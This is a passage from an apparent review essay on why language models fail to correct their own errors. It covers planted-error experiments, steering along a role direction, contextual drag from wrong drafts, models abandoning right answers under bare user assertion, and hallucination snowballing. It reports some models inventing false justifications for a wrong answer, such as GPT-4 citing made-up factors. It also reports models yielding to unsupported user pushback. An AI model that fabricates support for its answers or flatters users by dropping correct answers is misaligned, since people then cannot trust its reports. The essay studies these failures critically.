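Still, Tsui measured this improvement on planted errors, and a model that learns to correct those may not catch its own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training solutions, they replaced one to four steps with a wrong step, followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The training loss included those words and the correct step but not the wrong step,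 so that the models would not learn to make the mistake.

The models learned to recognize planted errors but mostly missed natural ones, which Wu and colleagues took from twin models trained only on correct solutions. Recognition fell from 94% on planted errors to 8% on natural ones for Qwen2.5 on Sudoku, and from 83% to 20% for Gemma 3 on multiplication. Qwen2.5 did best on multiplication, where it recognized 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%. When it failed to correct an error, it repeated the original wrong step a quarter of the time.

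For each of 100 natural multiplication errors per model, Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 planted errors for the same step. At least 95% of the natural errors appeared word for word among the planted ones, so unrealistic planted errors do not explain the gap. A more likely explanation is that a natural error occurs where the model's own calculation goes wrong, so repeating the calculation gives the same result. A random planted error usually differs from what the model would have calculated, which makes it easy to notice.

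Tsui's model was larger and learned from more varied text, so it might generalize better than these models did. But the 76.0% reduction is for errors that someone else put in the model's turn.

### Why one added word helps

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. On SCLI5, models did slightly better with "Wait" than when the error was the user's. "But" and "However" also helped, though less on the two harder datasets.

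A plausible explanation is that "Wait" often precedes a correction in ordinary text. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), the company Essential AI gave wrong reasoning followed by "Wait," to 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, an earlier open model, from before any post-training. With six datasets, there were 240 combinations of checkpoint and dataset. The model overcame at least one planted error in 231 of them and at least one of its own errors in 154. A single success is an easy criterion to meet, and the own-error test used only questions that all checkpoints of the same size had failed. But these models had never been trained to play an assistant, so at least some ability to correct errors comes from pretraining.

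The same experiment shows how the word works. The researchers compared "Wait," with no added text and with "Wait, I made a mistake". They found that accuracy after "Wait," followed

accuracy = e × a₁ + (1 − e) × a₀

where e is how often the model openly acknowledges an error, a₁ is its accuracy after the full admission, and a₀ is its accuracy with no added text when it does not acknowledge the error. Suppose that a₁ is 0.6, a₀ is 0.2 and the model takes the hint half the time. Its accuracy is then 0.4. "Wait," therefore has little effect unless the model reacts to it by writing that something is wrong. When the model does so, it performs about as well as if the text had already admitted the mistake. The share of cases in which it reacted grew with more pretraining.

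However, every answer in Self-Correction Bench is wrong, so the 89.3% does not measure how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a right answer. On SCLI5, 142 of the 286 questions ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller, and a model can answer these correctly just by switching to the other number. The two harder datasets require the model to find the right answer, so switching alone cannot explain the improvement on them.

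Kou and colleagues measured false alarms in a related test, in which the model itself chose whether to write "wait". They gave OLMo-3 partial solutions with and without a planted arithmetic error. The base model wrote "wait" within two sentences in 47.1% of cases with an error and 19.9% of cases without one. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. Both versions were therefore more likely to write "wait" when there was an error, but the word was not a reliable sign of one.

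### A direction for the conversational role

Tsui also looked for the effect of the label inside two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Using the GSM8K-SC errors, Tsui found a direction in the space of these numbers that separates text in the assistant's turn from the same text in the user's. Steering then changes the activations without changing the text. While the model processed an error in its own turn, Tsui replaced the activations h at layer 13 with

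h′ = h − |α| v

where v is the direction and |α| sets the strength. This moves the activations towards the state they would have if the error were the user's. As controls, Tsui moved them the opposite way and in a random direction by the same distance. At a strength of 3, the accuracies were:

| Model and dataset | Internal, unsteered | Steered | Random direction | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|
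| Llama, SCLI5 | 0.136 | 0.486 | 0.000 | 0.797 |
| Llama, GSM8K-SC | 0.019 | 0.258 | 0.019 | 0.652 |
| Llama, PRM800K-SC | 0.020 | 0.134 | 0.022 | 0.181 |
| Qwen, SCLI5 | 0.559 | 0.633 | 0.598 | 0.682 |
| Qwen, GSM8K-SC | 0.190 | 0.314 | 0.191 | 0.895 |
| Qwen, PRM800K-SC | 0.141 | 0.205 | 0.145 | 0.576 |

Steering clearly beat the random direction in five of the six cases. The exception was Qwen on SCLI5, where the blind spot was small to begin with. The steering direction came from one dataset of word problems but also worked on the others, so it is unlikely to encode something specific to those problems. These results are the best evidence that the role itself affects correction, because the words and their position stayed the same.

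But on GSM8K-SC, steering at this strength closed only 38% of the gap between internal and external accuracy for Llama and 18% for Qwen. A strength of 5 raised Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K-SC to 0.608 but cut Llama's accuracy on SCLI5 to 0.273. At that strength, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's message before correcting the error, as if it were replying to a user.

Adding "Wait" seems to help by some means other than shifting the model's activations along the role direction. Tsui found that the word's average shift along that direction was equivalent to a strength of 0.09 in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen, while even a strength of 1 had little or no effect in most of the six cases. Yet "Wait" raised Llama's accuracy on PRM800K-SC from 0.020 to 0.194 and Qwen's from 0.141 to 0.442. The model may be using what it learned in pretraining about text that follows a correction marker.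 Tsui made this comparison at a single layer, so "Wait" could still affect the role elsewhere in the model.

Two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters are also a narrow basis for a general claim. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 25 openly downloadable models from 14 developers. They placed the same text in an assistant, user or system message and checked whether the model's internal representation of the assistant version differed from the other two more than those two differed from each other. It did in 13 models but not in the other 12.

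Training seems to matter more than architecture, since Qwen3.8-27B has this internal mark and two earlier versions with the same architecture do not. When Li and colleagues edited the mark, models changed their answers about who had written a message, but their answers to a multiplication question and a question about the message's content remained at least 93% correct. These were not error-correction tasks, so the result does not contradict Tsui's. It suggests that models differ in how they represent the role, and that findings from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B may not apply to other models.

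### Errors the models made themselves

The 64.5% figure is for errors that Tsui planted. To see whether the effect matters for natural errors, Tsui took mistakes that three models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models as if a user had made them. In most cases, the models still failed to correct them.

| Model | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | Facts (RewardBench 2) |
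|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 6.1% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.4% | – | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.9% | 4.3% | 10.8% |

The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of the errors. Without the hardest competition problems, the ProcessBench figures rise to between 10.5% and 12.5%. The samples are small, with 76 to 274 errors each, and Qwen2.5's 5.3% on facts has a margin of error of 5.1 points.

The 64.5% blind spot compares accuracy under the two labels, which filters out errors that a model cannot fix under either. The lower percentages are shares of all the natural errors, including those the model did not know how to fix. Of 100 mistakes that one of these models makes and does not correct, changing the label would lead it to correct about 4 to 11.

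Tsui reasonably treats the figures as a lower bound on how many errors the models had the knowledge to catch, since a model may fail to use knowledge it has. But the figures also overstate the effect of the label, because a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck. Either way, for models of this size, most natural errors seem to come from missing knowledge or faulty reasoning that a new label does not fix. Larger models may have more of the knowledge they need, so a new label could help them correct a larger share of their errors.

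### A spectral model of the blind spot

In July 2026, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, proposed a mathematical account of these results. They assume that a model's internal state at each token is its state at the previous token plus an update:

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + f(hₜ₋₁, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A small error in the state then passes through a chain of matrices, one for each token. Their product F describes how the error grows or shrinks over the whole text. Its spectral radius ρ, the size of its largest eigenvalue, gives the long-run growth factor if F is applied again and again. Petrova and Vejsiu derive that the blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the error then never fades. A correction marker works, according to their second result, if its relative effect κ on the state exceeds

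κ* = (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

They also derive conditions under which reinforcement learning can teach a model to correct itself, and argue that the same theory covers image and video generators.

The proof's central assumption, that a token's state is the previous token's state plus an update, does not match how these models work. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, a token's state is built up from layer to layer. The proof also fails to explain the role of the label. It treats a user's error as a fixed token and the model's own error as a disturbance in the internal state. In Tsui's experiment, the experimenter planted the same tokens in both cases, so the proof assumes the difference it is supposed to explain.

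The threshold, κ*, is also vacuous when ρ is 1 or more, as Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge. At ρ = 1.31, the value reported for Llama-3-8B, κ* is −0.13, and since κ cannot be negative, any marker would work. When ρ is below 1, the threshold is positive, but the theory predicts no blind spot to fix. Petrova and Vejsiu use this range to account for "Wait", comparing its κ of 0.243 with the threshold of 0.026 at ρ = 0.95. The derivation also reverses an inequality. It shows that the error shrinks if κ is below the threshold, but concludes that κ must be above it.

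In tests on real models, Petrova and Vejsiu estimate ρ at 1.31 and 1.22 for two models trained on example answers, with blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%. For two reasoning models, the values are 0.81 and 0.74, with blind spots of 9.8% and 7.4%. These results fit the prediction, but the two pairs differ in many other ways, and four models are too few to show that ρ is the cause.

The reported figures are also inconsistent. The main results give a blind spot of 64.5% across the four models, but the four individual values average 35.7%, and 64.5% is Tsui's average for 14 models. The paper also claims that its predictions match the measured rates to within 3.2%, although the theory predicts only whether a blind spot exists, not its size. Neither the derivation nor these tests give good reason to accept the spectral account.

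### The reply from the likelihood view

A defender of the likelihood view can accept nearly all of Tsui's results. Fine-tuning on example answers uses the same loss as pretraining, but computes it only on the assistant's text. The role labels are part of the context, so the model can learn to correct errors at a different rate for each role.

Suppose that in the fine-tuning data, the assistant corrects a user's wrong sum 90% of the time, while a correction follows the assistant's own wrong sum 5% of the time. A model that matches these frequencies has a blind spot of 1 − 0.05/0.90 = 0.94. Maximum-likelihood training on that data is enough to produce it. Tsui's remedy is also maximum-likelihood training, but on data with more corrections. On this reading, the two views differ only about whether the data that matter are the published text of pretraining or the conversations of post-training.

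Comparing checkpoints from different stages of training could help show whether post-training creates the persistence. If a base model given plain text leaves as many errors uncorrected as the finished assistant does in its own turn, pretraining is enough to explain the persistence. If the base model corrects far more of them, post-training has suppressed an ability the model already had. The OLMo-2 results show that the ability exists before post-training, but they do not include this comparison.

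The reply does not cover post-training that isn't likelihood training, such as reinforcement learning. When people compare answers and prefer the one without a visible slip, reinforcement learning on those preferences can make corrections rarer than they are in any dataset. Training that rewards only the final answer can make corrections more common, because a correction that leads to the right answer earns the reward. It also lets the model practise on its own errors, whereas Wu and colleagues used planted mistakes.

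Self-delusion alone also doesn't explain why a model would correct a wrong sum in a user's message but leave the same sum in its own turn. The likelihood view can explain this difference only by including the chat data.

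## The view that any answer in the context pulls the model, whoever wrote it

A model may also stick to an answer simply because the answer is in its context. On this view, "The answer is 3" makes the model more likely to answer 3 again, whether the model itself, a user or a different model wrote it. Critiquing an external answer would then pull the model toward that answer instead of its own, and the safest way to get a fresh solution would be to show the model no answer.

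The idea resembles anchoring in people, whose estimates stay close to a number they have seen even after someone discredits it. It overlaps with the likelihood view, since training on mostly consistent text rewards a model for relying on its context. But this view doesn't require the model to wrongly treat its own output as evidence.

### Failed drafts in the prompt

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The eight tasks were four sets of competition mathematics problems, science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Redux), reasoning about code (CRUXEval-I) and a number puzzle, the Game of 24. Because of cost, they tested three closed models only on the mathematics.

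For each task, the researchers took wrong solutions from the three open models that did best unaided and used them as drafts. They kept only problems on which these models had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. They gave the model being tested the problem and one or two drafts, without the thinking behind them, and told it to check each draft step by step, give a verdict and then write a correct solution. For comparison, they also gave the model the problem alone.

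The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 21 problems from the HMMT 2025 competition, with 16 attempts per problem. The last column covers only attempts in which the model judged the draft wrong.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | One draft, prompt says it is wrong | One draft, model judges it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.2 | – | – |
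| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 | – | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 77.1 | 85.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 49.1 | 40.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 24.7 | 27.1 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 41.4 | 42.9 | 51.4 |

Most open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points of accuracy on the mathematics sets when given wrong drafts. Losses could be larger on other tasks. On 653 Game of 24 puzzles, Qwen3-32B fell from 78.5% to 43.4% with one wrong draft and to 25.5% with two. A few weaker models did slightly better with wrong drafts on one mathematics set. Cheng and colleagues chose problems that strong models sometimes fail, so these figures do not show the average loss in ordinary use. Prompt length alone does not explain the losses, because correct drafts also lengthen the prompt but generally raised accuracy. Removing the instruction to check the draft did not restore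 accuracy.

Some models read their own drafts, while others read only drafts by other models. GPT-OSS-20B was never among the best three, so it never saw its own drafts in this test, yet one wrong draft lowered its score by 19 to 38 points on every task. A model can therefore be misled by an answer it didn't write. Authorship could still add to the effect, since no condition presented the same draft both as the model's own and as someone else's.

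GPT-OSS-20B also did badly with its own answers, gradually losing accuracy when Cheng and colleagues gave it its previous answer as the draft for each new round. Accuracy steadily improved when they instead took the majority answer from separate attempts.

### Measuring what a model copies

In the Game of 24, the player combines four whole numbers into an expression that equals 24. Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 6, and a draft proposes (6 × 4) + (3 − 2), which equals 25. Changing the plus sign to a multiplication sign gives a correct solution. Another solution, (4 + 6 − 2) × 3, has a different structure.

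Cheng and colleagues drew each expression as a tree, with numbers at the tips and operations where the branches meet. The tree edit distance between two expressions is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one tree into the other. The distance between the draft above and its corrected version is 1.

Models wrote solutions closer to a wrong draft when they had read it than when they had not. The gap remained with two drafts, and when the researchers removed a line that allowed the model to reuse sound ideas. A solution close to a wrong draft can still be right, as in the example, so the distance measures the draft's influence, not whether the new answer is wrong.

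### Judging an answer and solving the problem afterwards

A model that reads a wrong answer may have to judge it, solve the problem, or do both. In a judging test, the model only has to say whether the answer is correct. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) describes a recovery test in which researchers prefill the model's reasoning with an unhelpful thought, let it continue, and compare its accuracy with that in runs without the thought. A model could do well on the judging test and badly on the recovery test.

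If models lost accuracy only because they mistook wrong drafts for right ones, a reliable warning should fix the problem. Cheng and colleagues therefore repeatedly told the model that the draft's final answer was incorrect, and told it not to copy that answer. Across the seven tasks other than MMLU-Redux, this cut Nemotron-32B's average loss from 17.3 points to 5.3 but raised GPT-OSS-120B's from 15.2 to 22.1.

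On MMLU-Redux, five of the six models that received the warning did better than they did with no draft. Cheng and colleagues note that this test depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. The multiple-choice format may also help, because ruling out one of four options raises the chance of guessing correctly from a quarter to a third.

The researchers then looked at attempts in which a model had itself correctly judged the draft wrong. GPT-OSS-20B still solved only 33.9% of these HMMT 2025 problems, compared with 57.2% of the same problems without a draft. Nemotron-32B did better than without a draft. This selection favours the models, because a model that judged the draft correctly probably also understood the problem. Nemotron-32B's gain is therefore weak evidence that a correct verdict protects a model from the draft's influence, but GPT-OSS-20B's loss is good evidence that it sometimes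 doesn't. In the Game of 24, new solutions generally still resembled the drafts after a correct verdict.

Two remedies helped. In one, the model first wrote a plan from the problem alone, then kept only the useful steps from the draft that fitted the plan. This raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on GPQA from 35.7% to 54.9%, close to the 58.2% it scored without a draft. In the other, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over after finding an error. Its accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024 problems, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on the 2025 set. It also became worse at using correct drafts.

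Earlier scores can also anchor a model's verdict. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) kept the answers fixed and showed the judging model a random score as if it came from an earlier evaluation. It concludes that such scores compromise the judge's independence. A judge in a fresh context should therefore not see earlier verdicts either.

### False answers earlier in a conversation

In *Contextual Drag*, the prompt presents the draft as something to check. In a conversation, a wrong answer is more often a user's suggestion or part of the assistant's own earlier reply. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) studied both cases and found that models repeated the mistakes. Mistakes in the context lowered the performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. Performance fell further as the number of repeated mistakes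 rose from one to five. On multiple-choice tests, the researchers picked the wrong option at random, so the effect does not require an error that the model would make itself.

A user can withdraw a false claim, but the words stay in the context. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) tested whether withdrawing the claim stops it from affecting the model's answers, using seven open models and 500 questions from each of two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and MMLU-Pro. In the clean condition, the model saw only the question. In the contaminated condition, a user first argued for the same wrong answer three times, moving from "might be" to "definitely", and the model replied each time. The user then asked the model to ignore the earlier preference.

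For a wrong answer w, Shnaidman measured the remaining influence as

gap = p(w | contaminated context, after the repair) − p(w | clean context)

Subtracting the clean probability matters because a model may assign some probability to a wrong answer even without pressure. On average, the wrong answer had a probability of 0.101 in the clean condition and 0.404 after the request to ignore the pressure, a gap of 0.303. The gap varied widely. It was −0.058 for Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA and 0.734 for Gemma-2-2B on MMLU-Pro.

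Shnaidman compared this request with other repairs. The table shows in how many of the 14 model-test combinations each repair brought the gap within 0.025 of zero and four other measures close to their clean values.

| Repair | What remains of the conversation | Restored |
|---|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the earlier preference | Everything | 2 |
| User admits the claim was wrong | Everything | 2 |
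| System message warns about unsupported claims | Everything | 2 |
| User asks the model to verify the facts | Everything | 3 |
| Neutral summary replaces the conversation | A summary without the wrong answer | 11 |
| Restated task excludes earlier claims | No earlier messages | 12 |
| Truncation before the final request | Only the request to ignore earlier preferences | 14 |
| Full deletion | Nothing | 14 |

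Full deletion necessarily succeeds because it leaves the same prompt as the clean condition. Truncation is more informative because it keeps the instruction to ignore earlier preferences and removes only what the model should ignore. In five combinations with large gaps, Shnaidman also removed the pressure step by step. The average gap was 0.462 with the full history, 0.408 without the strongest message, 0.278 without the two strongest and 0.001 without any of them.

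Adding trusted evidence also raised accuracy, from 36.8% to 92.9%, without deleting any of the conversation. The evidence came from the tests' reference answers, so the result shows that good information can overcome the pull, but not that a real system could find that information.

The most direct test of whether an answer's mere presence affects the model was a control in which nobody argued for the wrong answer. A message saying that some people mention the wrong answer raised its probability by 0.165, about half as much as the full pressure did. Even a message stating that the answer was unsupported or incorrect raised its probability by 0.072. A history of the same length without the wrong answer had almost no effect.

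These controls support the presence view but show its limits, because direct pressure had a larger effect than a mention of the answer. But the pressure condition also repeated the answer more often and included the model's own replies, so, as Shnaidman acknowledges, the experiment cannot separate the user's influence from the model's tendency to agree with itself.

### Giving way to a challenge

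Models do not always cling to their first answers, and users can often change them easily. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) collected pairs of conflicting answers to multiple-choice questions, one from the model under test and the other from a different model. The tested model's answer was right in about half of the pairs, and the other model's answer was right in the rest.

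In one condition, the model gave its answer and a user then replied with the other model's full reasoning. In another, the model acted as a judge and saw the question and both answers in a single message. Other conditions used shorter replies from the user. The table gives averages over eight models.

| How the other answer appears | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Difference, in points |
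|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the model's own, for a judge | 31.1% | 55.7% | 24.6 |
| User's reply with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21.1 |
| User's reply with part of the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% | 17.6 |
| Formal reply with the answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15.2 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 22.0 |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17.1 |

Models adopted the other answer in 56.1% of cases when a user presented it with full reasoning, and in 43.6% when the models acted as judges. The same two answers were in the context both times, so their presence alone cannot explain the difference. Seven of the eight models adopted it more often when the user presented it, while GPT-4o mini did so more often as a judge.

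Kim and Khashabi advise users who want to correct a model to present the disagreement as an evaluation in a new session, but this improves accuracy only slightly. If half of the original answers are right, the final accuracy is about 62% when the model judges the disagreement this way and 61% after a user's full argument. As a judge, the model keeps more of its right answers but also more of its wrong ones.

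The reply "The answer should be C" was the most persuasive, although it gave no reasons. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to its casual, assertive style. But the formal answer-only reply, which persuaded models far less often, differed in more than style, because it also included an instruction for the model to consider its earlier analysis.

### Resisting correct feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found models that failed to change their answers when they should have. A model attempted a problem and, if its answer was wrong, received feedback from GPT-4.1 mini, which had the right answer and, where available, the full solution. A filter hid the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The model could try up to ten more times, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback still in the context.

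The feedback helped, mostly in the first two to four rounds, but accuracy then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared the models' accuracy with a target, the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the valid feedback. Even the best models ended 15% to 25% below the target on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA.

The researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, still made on four tests after ten rounds. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of these errors to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. The category also includes cases where a model accepts the feedback but cannot carry out the correction. This probably affects the result for an unfamiliar form of multiplication, where no model exceeded 20% accuracy.

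Multiple-choice questions give better evidence of persistence. Models could find the right answer by trying each option in turn, but many kept choosing the same one or two. Making the output more random helped little on its own. Accuracy rose further when the researchers sampled 25 answers and discarded those the model had already tried, though it stayed below the target. The model's confidence in its first answer did not predict whether it would improve, which is evidence against overconfidence being the main cause.

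### Why the same models yield and resist

The two studies had three models in common: Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-4-Scout and Llama-4-Maverick. Llama-3.3-70B accepted "The answer should be C" in 97.7% of cases, yet it also levelled off below its target when it received correct feedback. The difference therefore cannot be that some models resist feedback and others accept it.

In Kim and Khashabi's study, the user names an answer or points towards one, so the model only has to select it. Jiang and colleagues hide the answer, so the model has to work it out, and it can repeat its mistake even after accepting that it made one.

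The contexts also differ. When a user says "C", the context gains a new answer for the model to copy. In *Feedback Friction*, the context fills with the model's own wrong attempts and never contains the right answer. If models tend to reuse answers from the context, they should adopt the user's answer in the first case and repeat their own in the second. Deleting the failed attempts while keeping the feedback would test this explanation, but Jiang and colleagues did not include that condition.

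Another difference is that Kim and Khashabi count every response to a challenge, whereas Jiang and colleagues focus on errors that remain after repeated feedback. Feedback can work well on average and still leave such errors. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model resolved 70% of the issues in a set of naturalistic examples without feedback and 89% with it. For a small model, the figures were 26% and 53%.

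### Predictions for the four arrangements

In its pure form, the presence view predicts that seeing a wrong answer will make a model do worse in all four arrangements than it would without seeing that answer, while seeing a right answer should help.

(a) When the model reflects in the same conversation, its wrong answer and visible reasoning remain in the context, so its next attempt should tend towards the same error. Asking it to check again, or telling it that the answer is wrong, should help only partly.

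If this view is right, moving the same words from the model's own turn to a user's message should make no difference. Tsui's results contradict this, because models corrected far more planted errors when the errors were labelled as the user's. Other experiments also contradict it, because labelling an answer as another model's removed the extra confidence. The view also implies that a fresh context should help to the extent that it removes the wrong reasoning, but that the answer itself should still pull the model towards it.

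On this view, another author's wrong answer should mislead the model as much as an equally persuasive wrong answer of its own. Even if the model correctly judges the other author's answer to be wrong, it may still solve the problem worse than if it had never read that answer.

(d) When the model answers first and then sees another answer, both should pull on its final answer, but their presence alone does not determine which pulls harder. Kim and Khashabi's results suggest that wording and position matter, and models can also give opposing advice too much weight. If both answers are wrong, a switch from one to the other may look like successful criticism even though the model has only changed which answer it is anchored to.

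## Whether early errors cause later hallucinations

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. According to the common argument, a model that makes one false statement may not only persist in it but also make new errors because of it, which researchers call snowballing. Several errors in one answer don't prove this, because a model with little knowledge of a subject will get many things wrong anyway.

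### Answering first and justifying afterwards

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave the phenomenon its name. They tested ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

- Is this number, between 1,000 and 20,000, prime? (It always was.)
- Did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? (None did.)
- Does a series of flights lead from one city to another, given a list of 12 flights among 14 cities? (None did.)

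GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT 98.40%. A language model does a limited amount of computation per token, while testing a large number for factors or tracing a route takes many steps in sequence, so the models could not complete the calculation before producing the first word. ChatGPT got 39.87% of the questions right and GPT-4 only 16.6%. Scores can fall below 50% because every question in a set has the same correct answer, so a model that tends to give the other answer gets nearly all of them wrong.

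When the models' first word was wrong, they always went on to justify it. Asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 said no and claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685, and when the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 said it is not. They did the same for the other wrong answers, asking the same model about the false claim from each explanation in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67.37% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87.03%.

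Many of the false explanations therefore did not come from missing knowledge. A prime number has no factors to cite, so after writing "No" GPT-4 could only retract the answer, as it did in a few cases, or invent factors. These results are good evidence that a wrong answer can lead to a second false statement. The percentages may be too high, though, because the right reply to the check was always "no" in the published examples, and a model that tends to say "no" would do well on such checks without knowing much.

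Asking the models to think step by step removed most of the errors, leaving error rates of 0% on the senator questions, at most 10% on the prime questions and at most 30% on the flight questions. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a claim that it rejected when asked separately. In one case, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left a city when only two did, and then listed a third. Reasoning first means the model commits to an answer later, but a mistake in the reasoning can still lead to more mistakes. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) reports that later reasoning models also very often misstate facts partway through their reasoning that they get right when asked separately. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) adds that long reasoning can amplify early errors by elaborating on them.

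The result is consistent with a model treating its own words as evidence, since the first word carried little information and the rest of the answer relied on it. It is also consistent with the other explanations of persistence, because the wrong "No" was both in the assistant's turn and in the context.

### A long task of trivial steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, looked for the effect in a task that requires no knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first seven tested, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

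A constant error rate of 5% per turn could explain that much, by the compounding-error argument. But the models' error rate per turn also rose as the task went on, which could be because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained mistakes.

To separate the two, the researchers wrote the model's earlier answers themselves, set the share that was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as right if it correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier mistakes were not counted again.

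When all the earlier answers were right, length alone still made smaller models less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. When some earlier answers were wrong, accuracy at turn 100 fell, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters all became less accurate despite their size. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.

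Because the researchers set the error rate themselves, this is better causal evidence than the snowballing study provides. The effect is slightly different, though, because the model isn't defending a claim: a wrong total at turn 40 doesn't require a wrong addition at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues compare the effect to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A history full of wrong sums resembles a set of examples with wrong answers. Larger models learn better from examples, which may be why size did not help. The planted errors were always in the assistant's turns, so the experiment does not show whether the same errors in a user's messages would do as much harm.

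The researchers tried three remedies:

- **Thinking mode.** Qwen3 models that reason before each answer kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right result instead of continuing the pattern, or it may have helped that their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context.
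- **Self-checking.** The prompt told models to verify their last total, and recompute it if necessary, before each new step. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checks filled their context and accuracy then dropped sharply. Thinking Qwen3 models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself.
- **A shorter window.** Keeping only the most recent turns let a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters work accurately for much longer. This suits a running total, where only the latest value matters, but would fail on a task that needs older information.

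Thinking does not protect models from every error in the context. Cheng and colleagues found that some reasoning models stayed well below their normal accuracy even after correctly judging a draft to be wrong. The drafts were attempts at the same problem the model had to solve. In the running-total task, earlier turns answer different questions, which may make them easier to ignore.

A single mistake can also persist without causing new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, number a long series of records. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval added 10 to one of the model's earlier counts, it continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never returned to the right one. It still added one correctly at each step, so it made no further errors by Sinha and colleagues' measure,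 even though every count after the change was wrong. When Serval included a reminder of the true count before each message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

Outside such tests, a mistake may also change the situation the model is working in. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the planted histories had no environment for the errors to change. If an agent (a model that acts through software tools) has booked the wrong flight, deleting the record of the booking from its history leaves the booking in place and removes the information the agent needs to cancel it.

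Sinha and colleagues also read annotated agent failures from three more realistic benchmarks and estimated that 20%, 33% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning. They caution that judging whether a single step is correct in these tasks is subjective. However, *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents that had already recovered from one error by themselves also recovered from 56.8% of their later errors, and from 76.0% when the later error was of the same type. Evidently, performance can improve after an error if the history also contains the correction.

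### Errors that cluster in long answers

People usually worry about snowballing in ordinary factual writing, such as a biography in which an error in the second sentence leads to more errors later. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 open models on 600 topics, half from popular Wikipedia pages and half from obscure ones. Each model answered five questions per topic, once separately and once combined into a single long request. In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first fact to 30.1% on the fifth.

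Errors also came in runs. Accuracy was 45% when no error came directly before and 24% after three errors in a row. It was 30% when no correct answer came directly before and 57% after four correct answers in a row. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues see this as confirmation of snowballing.

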